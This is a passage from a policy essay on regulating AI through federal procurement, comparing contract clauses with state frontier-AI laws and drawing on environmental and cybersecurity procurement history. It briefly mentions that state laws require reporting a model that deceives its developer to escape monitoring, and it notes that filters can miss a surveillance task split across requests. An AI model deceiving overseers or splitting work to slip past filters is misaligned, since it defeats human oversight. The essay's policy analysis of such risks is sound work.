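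But the agreement also allows all lawful purposes, and the excerpts don't cover what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. In his AI strategy, Hegseth asks for models without such constraints. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. The protection could therefore weaken if OpenAI's models fell behind.

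Filters can also miss a task that is split across requests. The officer at the naval base could ask for the matching phones in one request and turn nighttime coordinates into addresses in another, and each request might look harmless. Tillipman warns that when a model reaches the military through another company's product, as ChatGPT does through Palantir's Maven, the contract between the two companies may govern its use. OpenAI's published agreement doesn't mention Palantir.

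Even a perfect filter would leave a company's engineers deciding in private what the military may do, which the administration objected to in Anthropic's case. People who distrust the government's use of AI want legislation too. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) accepts that purchasing is often an appropriate way to pursue policy, but calls for "serious and proactive legal restrictions" on the government's collection of personal data.

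### What a clause and a statute reach

Three states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, finalized in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. All three cover developers of "frontier models," which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to pass it by 2027. The firm reads the laws as applying to any such developer whose models people in those states can use.

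Only California's law is fully in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | GSA's AI clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since October 19 | In force since January | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Registration starts January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
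| Companies covered | Contractors selling language models to agencies, and subcontractors that handle government data | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| Internal use before release | No known duty | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
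| Public reporting | No known duty; documents go to the agency | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same, plus a state list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause; 7 days for weakened safeguards | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
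| Audits | The agency may run its own tests | None required | None required | Independent audit every year |
| Penalties | Suspension, contract remedies and possible False Claims Act damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |

The most important difference is that the state laws cover models a developer hasn't released. A company can use a powerful new model in its own research for months before selling it to anyone, and a purchasing clause doesn't apply until there is a sale. The state laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. The summaries are confidential, and in California developers can choose their own reasonable schedule for sending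 them. Even so, a state could learn about a dangerous model before a federal buyer had any right to ask about it.

The laws also require developers to report some events that GSA's clause would cover only if they breached the contract. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the laws count a theft of model weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer whose best model had just been stolen might not have to report the theft.

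Illinois's audits go beyond anything in GSA's clause. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and it can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company met its legal duties and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size, and a company that sells to the government may risk more under its contract than under the statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois adopted New York's structure, in which a first violation costs at most $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a developer lied to win a $10 million federal order and a court found the product worthless, triple damages under the False Claims Act could reach $30 million.

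The three laws do little about military use. Each excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy term in a classified agreement could override the duty to report an incident to California. New York's law has no such provision. States can regulate how developers manage their models, but the public law that Tillipman wants for military AI would have to come mainly from Congress.

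### Until Congress acts

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In June, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* described federal legislation as stalled and reported that prominent members of both parties had sharply criticized a new bipartisan House draft. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

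A defender of contracts can therefore ask what the alternative is. As Tillipman acknowledges, the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes apply whatever a contract contains, so OpenAI's ban on monitoring people with purchased data does not weaken existing law. This is a good reason to negotiate such terms now. But the ban does not protect people monitored with another supplier's model, and it would be a mistake for officials to use the contract as a reason not to legislate.

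Statutes are also slow, and legislators often weaken them. Newsom vetoed California's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. A draft of SB 53 included annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law has none. New York's final act cut the maximum fines by 90%, and Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* calls it "narrower and less punitive" than the version legislators passed in June 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, announced stronger surveillance terms three days after it announced its deal. But the parties could presumably weaken those terms just as quickly, whereas state legislators have since built on California's law. Illinois adopted outside audits nine months after SB 53 became law.

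The most promising reply is that a contract can serve as a first draft of a law. Voluntary commitments have worked in a similar way. In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, then required all large developers to do so. Contract terms could follow the same path, especially if several companies accept the same wording. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer its terms to every AI lab. But legislators can't copy terms they haven't seen, which is a good reason to publish the whole agreement.

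Statutes could also give contracts legal effects that protect companies more than the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A qualifying agreement with a federal agency would count as meeting those requirements. The agreement could then help decide whether an injured person outside it could recover damages.

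The Trump administration has also tried an approach that is neither statute nor contract. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The framework could cover models that no agency intends to buy. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

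An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details. Tillipman's objection to unpublished terms is even stronger here than against OpenAI's agreement, which the company published in part.

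## Do the conditions change what everyone is sold? The environmental record and AI

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, but it can still change what other people buy. If a computer maker redesigns its machines to win a federal order and then sells the same machines in shops, private customers get the new design too. Economists call this spillover. Supporters of governing AI through purchasing rely on spillover when they predict that California's terms will influence the whole AI market.

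### One version or two

A supplier that accepts a procurement condition can make the required change to everything it sells, or it can make a separate version for the government. Changing everything costs the extra amount per unit, multiplied by the number of units sold to private customers. A separate version costs a fixed amount for design, testing and upkeep. The units sold to the government don't affect the comparison, because they need the change either way. The supplier therefore saves money by selling one version to everyone when:

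extra cost per unit × commercial units < fixed cost of a separate government version

The table uses invented numbers for a company that sells 2 million computers a year to private customers and for an AI developer whose models answer 100 billion private requests a year.

| Condition | Cost of extending it to private customers | Cost of a separate version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep mode, at $2 per computer | $4 million | $10 million | One version |
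| Recycled case, at $15 per computer | $30 million | $10 million | Two versions |
| Simple filter, at 0.01 cents per request | $10 million | $50 million | One version |
| Second model to check every answer, at 0.1 cents per request | $100 million | $50 million | Two versions |

The extra cost includes any sales the company loses because private customers dislike the change, so a filter that is cheap to run can still be expensive overall. Growth in the AI developer's private business also makes spillover less likely. If that business grew tenfold, running the simple filter for everyone would cost $100 million, and the separate version would become cheaper.

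The supplier can also decline the sale. If the AI developer expected only $8 million in profit from the government, even the $10 million filter would not be worth adding.

Some conditions, such as documenting a model or protecting its weights, cost almost nothing per unit, so they are the most likely to carry over to what other customers buy.

Some AI developers have already paid to build a separate version for government. National security agencies have used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for them, since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Once a company maintains two versions,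 adding another difference between them costs much less than creating the second version did.

Separate versions also protect private customers from conditions that weaken safeguards. Anthropic's looser usage policy for the military did not apply to its commercial customers. Other developers accepted "any lawful use", which may also have changed nothing for the public.

### Energy Star and EPEAT

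In the early 1990s, most office computers ran at full power all day, even when no one was using them. ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) describes a large manufacturer that considered adding low-power states to its main products until its marketing department told the developers not to bother. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created a voluntary label, Energy Star, for computers and monitors that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle, about 70% below normal use.

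President Clinton then ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the standard. In the order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), he called the government the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models, including printers, qualified for the label, and all the major manufacturers had joined the program.

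The model would predict this. Manufacturers were already developing power-saving features for laptops, and by 1992 they no longer saw the technology as the main obstacle. Because the feature was cheap and the customer was huge, few companies would have had a reason to keep a second, less efficient product line.

However, it is hard to tell how much of the change the order caused. The EPA had already persuaded manufacturers to sign agreements to make more efficient products, as Johnson and Zoi (1992) described in *Energy Star Computers*. The label, the agreements and the order all came within about a year, and no comparable group of products had the label without the order. The EPA estimates that efficient office equipment has saved customers more than $50 billion on energy bills, but the agency has an interest in the program's success, and the figure covers the whole program over two decades.

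The first standard required only that a computer be able to sleep. Later versions required manufacturers to turn sleep mode on before shipping. A similar gap between supplying a feature and having it in use could appear in AI if a developer gave every customer a safeguard that the customer could turn off.

Clinton's order on recycled paper, also from 1993, shows when spillover is less likely. John Easton, a spokesman for the paper industry, said in Waste360's *RECYCLING* that mills could supply the 2% of the market that the federal government bought. If the entire market wanted paper with 20% recycled content, he said, "we couldn't do it." The head of a recycling coalition, however, expected the order to set a standard for private buyers too. The paper industry had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, but Easton's account matches what the model predicts when a change is costly and the customer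 is small.

EPEAT rates electronics on their materials and recyclability as well as their energy use. Under a 2007 executive order, 95% of the personal computers in federal facilities had to be on the EPEAT register, according to *Covered Product Category*, a guide from the Federal Energy Management Program. Researchers have studied EPEAT's effect on private sales much less than they have studied green building rules.

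Public buyers may have helped keep Apple in EPEAT without changing what it sold. In the summer of 2012, Apple withdrew its computers from EPEAT. San Francisco officials said the city would stop buying Macs, other customers complained, and Apple soon returned, calling the withdrawal a mistake. It did not have to redesign anything. EPEAT's reviewers later decided that Apple's newest laptop, which had a glued-in battery, met the standard.

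### Green buildings in California

The strongest evidence comes from *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, in which Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet a green standard. The standard was usually LEED, a rating system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The rules did not apply to private developers, and Simcoe and Toffel examined whether developers in those cities registered more buildings for LEED anyway.

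Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and greener to begin with, so comparing them with all other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities between 2001 and 2008. They matched 26 cities that had adopted a policy with 180 that had not, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. They left out the state's four largest cities, which had no good match.

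For each year a policy was in force, a city had about 2.1 more private registrations than the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase, relative to an average total of 7.4 per city over the whole period. Private registrations also rose by about 12% in neighboring cities that had no policy. This strengthens the finding, because officials in a city with a policy might have given green builders easier permits, but that would not explain the extra registrations in neighboring cities.

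The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after the policies began. Growth in private registrations increased in the cities with policies, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it could have been chance. The increase was significant in the neighboring cities, where the sample was larger. On this evidence, the policies probably caused some private green building, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

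Almost every building has its own design, so the choice between one version and two cannot explain this result. Simcoe and Toffel think developers were waiting for architects and contractors who understood LEED, who in turn were waiting for customers. A city that promised to build to the standard gave architects and contractors a reason to learn it, and private developers could then hire them. Cities with a policy gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than their matched cities.

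Two other explanations fit the data less well. The effect was no larger in cities whose residents already cared about the environment, as it should have been if the policies had mainly made people aware of LEED. It was also no larger in small cities, where suppliers had less competition, as it should have been if the policies had mainly lowered suppliers' prices. An earlier study by Kenneth Corts found a similar pattern in fuel. When governments bought vehicles that could run on ethanol, more local filling stations began to sell it.

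A procurement condition could work this way in AI if it required testing by an outside organization. Testing firms would gain steady work and could hire more staff, and a hospital or bank could then use them too. GSA's clause does little to create a testing industry because it relies mostly on suppliers' own records and attestations and the government's own tests. California's planned system of certified assessors is more likely to create one.

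Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations, in which developers declare that they intend to seek certification. They did not measure whether the buildings used less energy. They also warn against applying their result to markets where the government buys little. Federal, state and local governments accounted for about 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair, far more than any government's share of the AI market.

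### Green contracts in Europe

European governments often justify green purchasing as a way to encourage new products, but environmental criteria in a tender may simply favor companies that were already green. Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?*, tried to separate the two effects using data on German firms. They found that winning a contract with green criteria raised a firm's chance of introducing a more environmentally friendly product by 20 percentage points on average, but had no significant effect on whether firms adopted greener production processes.

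Small and medium-sized firms accounted for the result, and the effect on larger firms was not significant. *Green Public Procurement Criteria Encourage Green Product Innovation*, a summary from Krieger's institute, ZEW, reports that the effects differed between 2008 and 2014, which is a reason not to treat 20 points as a constant.

Krieger and Zipperer used difference-in-differences, a method that tries to remove the gaps between firms that would have existed without the contracts. It gives the right answer only if nothing else was pushing the firms that won contracts toward greener products. The study also measures innovation rather than spillover, and a firm could develop a greener product for its public customers while still selling the old one to everyone else.

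A public contract can be a large part of a small company's income and may determine what it develops next. The companies that build the most capable AI models are very large, so the German results give little reason to expect public contracts to have the same effect on them.

### The government's share of AI revenue

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each capped at $200 million like Anthropic's, so the four together were worth at most $800 million. The $200 million was a small fraction of Anthropic's $14 billion in annual revenue, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (February 2026).

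The fraction has since shrunk. Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, which made its finances much easier to examine. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, in the 12 months to September 30, implying total revenue of about $35 billion. If the Defense Department had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have supplied about 0.3% of that total.

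In the most recent quarter, July through September, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, it took in as much as the whole $200 million about every 26 hours.

Total federal spending on AI is harder to measure, because agencies buy it inside larger contracts and define it in different ways. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted about $675 million committed under federal AI contracts in the year to August 2023, covering many kinds of AI besides language models. Even if that had grown tenfold by 2026, it would be less than half of what Anthropic alone took in over three months.

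These comparisons leave out indirect sales. Contractors such as Palantir build Claude and other models into products they sell to the government, and some contractors use AI to do their government work. Including these sales would raise the government's share, though probably not close to the share it had of the computer market in 1993.

In 2025 the leading developers offered their products to agencies for almost nothing. That April, GSA had started OneGov, a program to negotiate prices with technology companies for the whole government instead of leaving each agency to buy through resellers. In August OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also charged $1, Google charged 47 cents, and in September xAI agreed to 42 cents. Each price covered a whole agency, however many employees used the product.

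Those prices could not have covered the cost of running the models. The companies presumably hoped that federal employees would come to depend on their products and that agencies would pay more later. An agency paying $1 has little immediate leverage, because the company would lose almost no income if the agency canceled. The agency can threaten only to withhold future purchases, and that threat becomes less credible as its staff get used to the product, since switching would disrupt their work.

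A one-dollar price also leaves no revenue to pay for compliance. A developer that gave its product away to enter the federal market might accept a cheap condition to stay there, but an expensive one would add to its losses. GSA was still signing up suppliers in October 2026, when *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported discounts lasting until September 30, 2028.

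### Other reasons to accept conditions

When the Defense Department threatened Anthropic in February, the company could have withstood the loss of direct revenue. The larger danger was losing customers who also worked for the government. Axios reported that a supply chain risk designation would require the Pentagon's many contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest American companies were its customers. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), unnamed insiders put the possible loss at tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

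Section 889 of the 2019 defense act applies its ban on Huawei equipment to a contractor's whole business, so the contractor can't comply by making a separate version for the government. A similar rule for AI safety could bar agencies from buying from any developer that left any of its models unprotected, including those sold only to private customers. The developer would then have to protect all its models or give up federal sales.

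In Anthropic's case, the formal designation was narrower than the threat, and Amodei wrote in March that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Anthropic's revenue was 45% higher in the third quarter than in the second. Mowshowitz considered that slow by the company's standards, but mainly blamed customers' disappointment with some of its models. The figures show that a developer could lose the Pentagon's business and keep growing very quickly, but not that the designation was harmless, since revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

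Reputation may matter more than any contract. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that government actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A bank might hesitate to rely on a supplier that the government calls a security risk, whatever the label's legal scope. But a company may also resist a condition to protect its reputation, as the user boycott of OpenAI suggests.

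Security accreditation gives developers another reason to stay in the federal market. In June 2025, GSA and the Defense Department cleared Claude for some of the most sensitive unclassified government data. Such approvals take a long time to earn, so a company that has one is reluctant to waste it and has an advantage over competitors without one. They may do less for ordinary customers, because an approval covers a particular service and the systems it runs on, and a developer can run its commercial service on other systems.

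The strength of these pressures also depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the share sale, an entity owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the founders can turn down profitable government work that other shareholders might want.

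The clearest case of federal action changing what Anthropic sold to everyone involved export controls rather than purchasing. To comply with the Commerce Department's export restrictions in June, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers. One of them, Fable 5, was a general commercial product. The restrictions affected private customers immediately, unlike the Pentagon's far more public campaign over contract terms.

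### How to measure spillover in AI

The best evidence would be a change in a commercial model after a federal clause took effect, with a good reason to think the clause caused it. GSA's clause has applied to new contracts since October 19, 2026, so researchers could already give the same questions to a developer's commercial models from before and after that date and check for behavior GSA asks for, such as acknowledging uncertainty.

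Researchers would need to run the same test on developers that do not sell to the US government, because every developer changes its models often and for many reasons. If only the federal suppliers' commercial models improved, and mainly in the ways the clause covers, spillover would be a plausible explanation. If a supplier's government model changed while its commercial one did not, the supplier probably chose to make two versions.

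Even a careful test would have problems. Simcoe and Toffel could compare more than 200 cities, but only a handful of companies make leading AI models, so one unusual company could distort the result. President Trump announced the Unbiased AI Principles in July 2025, so developers may also have reacted before October. And private customers want accurate answers too, so a company might have made the same improvement without a federal clause.

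A condition that few private customers had asked for, such as the 30-day trial of major new versions in GSA's clause, would be easier to study. If a developer that had always given private customers a two-week trial switched to 30 days for everyone soon after signing a federal contract, that would be fairly convincing evidence that the contract led to the change. An internal document giving the contract as the reason would be stronger evidence.

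If the government publishes developers' answers to agencies' questions under M-26-04, researchers could also use those answers to learn whether California or EU rules had changed a product sold to the federal government.

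## Are the conditions obeyed? The cybersecurity record and AI so far

A procurement condition can help private customers only if suppliers meet it. Cybersecurity offers the longest record of whether they do. The Defense Department has set security conditions for its suppliers for more than forty years, sometimes checking their claims and sometimes accepting them without checks.

### The Orange Book

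In August 1983 the department published criteria for grading the security of computer products, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users decide who could open their files and kept a record of what each user did. From B1 upward, the system itself also enforced the rules on classified information, so a program could not copy a secret file to a place where someone without clearance could read it. Evaluators from a center inside the National Security Agency, rather than the vendors, examined each product and decided its grade.

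The center expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as government customers demanded better security. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) describes how little of that demand appeared. By 1990 evaluators had completed 12 C2 evaluations, but only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment canceled a high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM gave its B2 system to a consulting firm rather than keep selling it.

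Agencies had some reason not to ask for more. The Naval Research Laboratory tried out a military message system built on the strict rules and found it almost unusable. Private companies had no use for those rules, so a vendor had to recover the whole cost of a B2 product from a few government buyers.

The government then settled for a lower standard. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92." Completed evaluations, at all grades, rose from three in 1989 to 17 in 1994. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so an agency could hardly have bought a commercial system without a C2 grade.

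The grade turned out to mean little, even though the compliance record looks like a success. In the late 1990s an international scheme with similar methods replaced the Orange Book. At about the same time, outside researchers began demonstrating flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products proved just as vulnerable as the rest. Vendors had spent much of their effort satisfying the evaluators. They paid people to write design documents that their own programmers did not use, and argued over the meaning of terms. One entry in an online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security."

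Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's program for developing secure software, thinks the book's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. He credits it with making vendors take security more seriously but doubts the government was ever a big enough customer to change how they built their products. Most major vendors eventually met the condition the government enforced, but the government still did not get secure computers.

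### Suppliers' own scores

The department's main security condition now applies to a supplier's own computers. Since 2016, a clause in defense contracts has required companies that hold "controlled unclassified information" to meet 110 security requirements. This information is sensitive but not secret, like the drawings for an aircraft part. The requirements come from Special Publication 800-171 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and many are ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

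At first, a company claimed to meet the requirements simply by signing the contract. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined some suppliers' networks and found that the suppliers did not consistently meet the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The failings included weak passwords.

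From November 30, 2020, suppliers had to give the department a score. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most of the requirements it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is −203. The company calculates its own score, and in most cases nobody checks it.

A score is still self-attestation, but it is a much more specific claim than a signature, so investigators can more easily prove it false. The Justice Department has brought several False Claims Act cases over the 110 requirements.

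MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after investigators sent it a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

In 2025, Georgia Tech settled a whistleblower case brought by two former members of its cybersecurity team for $875,000. The Justice Department alleged that the university had reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for a computing environment that did not exist, and that a lab doing military research had gone without antivirus software. CMMC Compliance Guide's *Cyber AB Town Hall Breakdown* presents the case as a lesson for all contractors.

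In June 2026 LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had submitted false claims for payment on two Navy contracts, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The claims were allegedly false because LOGZONE was not meeting the contracts' security requirements. Government assessors had scored the company at −170 on a scale from −203 to 110.

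In each case, someone who knew the supplier's network had compared it with the requirements and could tell investigators what was wrong. Without such a person, a false score can go uncorrected for years. LOGZONE's alleged failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025.

These cases don't show how many of the department's roughly 200,000 suppliers fall short, because investigators pursue the cases they can prove. Georgia Tech and LOGZONE also settled allegations that no court had tested. But MORSECORP's score was wrong by 246 points, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a score that a supplier calculates for itself and doesn't expect anyone to check.

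### Outside assessors

In 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) so that someone other than the supplier would check compliance. Companies complained that the first version was too complicated, and the department simplified it in 2024. Most companies with controlled information would have to hire a private assessment firm every three years. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a company would need to score at least 80% to get a conditional certificate, and would then have 180 days to close the remaining gaps. It would also have to affirm every year that it still complied.

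The department started with self-assessments on November 10, 2025, and planned to introduce outside assessments a year later. Certification was far behind from the start. NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2* reports 431 certificates in late October 2025, when the department expected about 80,000 companies to need one eventually. By the end of March 2026 there were 1,074, and PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* put the number at about 1,100, with 103 firms authorized to do assessments.

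Assessors issued roughly 130 certificates a month that winter. At that pace, a little over 2,000 companies would have been certified by early December, under 3% of the expected total. To keep 80,000 companies certified, assessors would have needed to complete more than 2,200 assessments a month, or about 22 per assessment firm, compared with the monthly average of between one and two per firm that winter.

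The shortage was less urgent than these figures suggest, because on November 10 the department would only begin adding the requirement to new contracts. But GAO had warned in March that the department had not assessed the risk of having too few assessors. Department officials told GAO that they could issue waivers if problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that too many could defeat the purpose of the assessments.

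On July 13, 2026, the department suspended outside assessment. In a memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, it said that "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" were driving small businesses away from defense work. Byte Back (2026) describes a companion memo instructing contracting officers to remove outside assessment from solicitations, and from existing contracts when they next extended or modified them.

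The cost figures are only a limited argument against outside assessment. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Secureframe reports that the agency's figure for a self-assessment, which suppliers still have to do, was about $388,600. On these estimates, suspending outside assessment saves a firm about a third of the cost. The department's 2024 rule put the cost of an outside assessment at only about $105,000 for a small company, but left out the cost of the security measures themselves on the grounds that contracts already required them.

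The department then asked companies for their views. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said it received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes a news investigation based on the department's internal summaries of 997 responses. Some respondents complained about assessors' fees, and many others about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect.

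Most of those are costs of meeting the requirements rather than of proving compliance. A company that had met all 110 for years would have found the assessment fee annoying, but it would not have needed much new software. So some suppliers were probably asking for relief from requirements they had already told the department they met. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* also attributes the halt partly to companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards.

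The complaint about uncertainty is fairer. If officials mark documents carelessly, a main contractor may impose the full requirements on a subcontractor that never sees anything sensitive. The Professional Services Council wanted the department to fix such problems without weakening the requirements. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who helped create the program, went further, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

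By late October the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). They included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work companies had done under other security standards, and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessment. The department had not approved any of them by the end of the month.

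In the meantime, the 110 requirements still apply, and suppliers are back to scoring themselves. The Department of War also promises "select government-led assessments," the kind that caught LOGZONE, in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Under the department's current rules, a company with controlled information assesses itself every three years and must file an annual affirmation of compliance or its status lapses.

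Some main contractors have been stricter than the government. In April, before the suspension, L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that handled controlled information to prove by July 30 that they had any certification their contracts required. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip a risk questionnaire if they report meeting the 110 requirements, although it accepts self-assessments as well as outside ones. Main contractors have their own reasons to care, since a hacker who breaks into a small supplier may find the larger company's designs there.

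Civilian agencies also rely on suppliers' word. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed extending similar security duties to nearly every federal contractor that handles controlled information. Contractors would attest to their own compliance, with no outside assessment. OMB has stopped requiring agencies to collect security attestations from software makers.

### What AI contracts contain

Many government contracts for AI contain few conditions for a supplier to obey. Kim and Kesari based their proposal for state purchasing partly on a study of contracts in Utah, California and Florida. They sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts by subject and classed 77% as boilerplate, such as clauses on what happens after a natural disaster. Another 5.3% concerned transparency, including audit rights and duties to report, 3.0% concerned cybersecurity, and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability.

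The last figure works out to about 90 provisions, so at least about 125 of the 215 contracts had none. Transparency provisions were more common, at about 200, or nearly one per contract on average. These counts don't measure how strict a provision is, and a single well-written right to audit could be worth more than ten vague promises. But if a contract has no provision on bias testing, the supplier has no such obligation to breach.

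Officials may also be unable to check a system they have already bought. Kim and Kesari cite Arkansas, which could not explain the details of a model it used to decide Medicaid benefits. In Idaho, a state agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying the formula was a vendor's trade secret.

In "Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI" (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside the conventional purchasing process, for example through free trials or purchases too small to need competitive bids. A condition that officials apply only during competitive bidding would miss these systems. The interviews can't establish how common this is nationally, but they reveal a gap that a study of signed contracts would not find.

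The federal government has more staff and more detailed instructions, but it too has been slow. In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, even though it was already buying a good deal of AI. More recently, agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write the Unbiased AI Principles into their buying policies. The Energy Department's instructions for carrying out Vought's memorandum are dated May 8, about eight weeks after the deadline, and GSA's clause took effect in October. Two agencies are too few to judge the rest by, but both buy a lot of technology and had good reason to be on time.

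The Energy Department's letter does not yet cover the contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories, because officials had not worked out how to apply the principles to research. Those contracts account for most of the department's contract spending.

Where the letter does apply, the supplier mostly checks itself. The Energy Department's clause requires the supplier to test its model for bias using government-approved tests, confirm every year that the model still complies, and give the government a summary of the results on request. If the supplier breaks the clause and does not fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. Officials are also supposed to make sure that a system passes tests for accuracy, bias and security before anyone uses it. If they run those tests themselves, they will have evidence that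 did not come from the supplier, which the Defense Department lacked for most of its suppliers.

### What an assessor could check

Imagine that an agency hires an outside assessor to check an AI supplier on two duties: reporting incidents within 72 hours, and truth-seeking.

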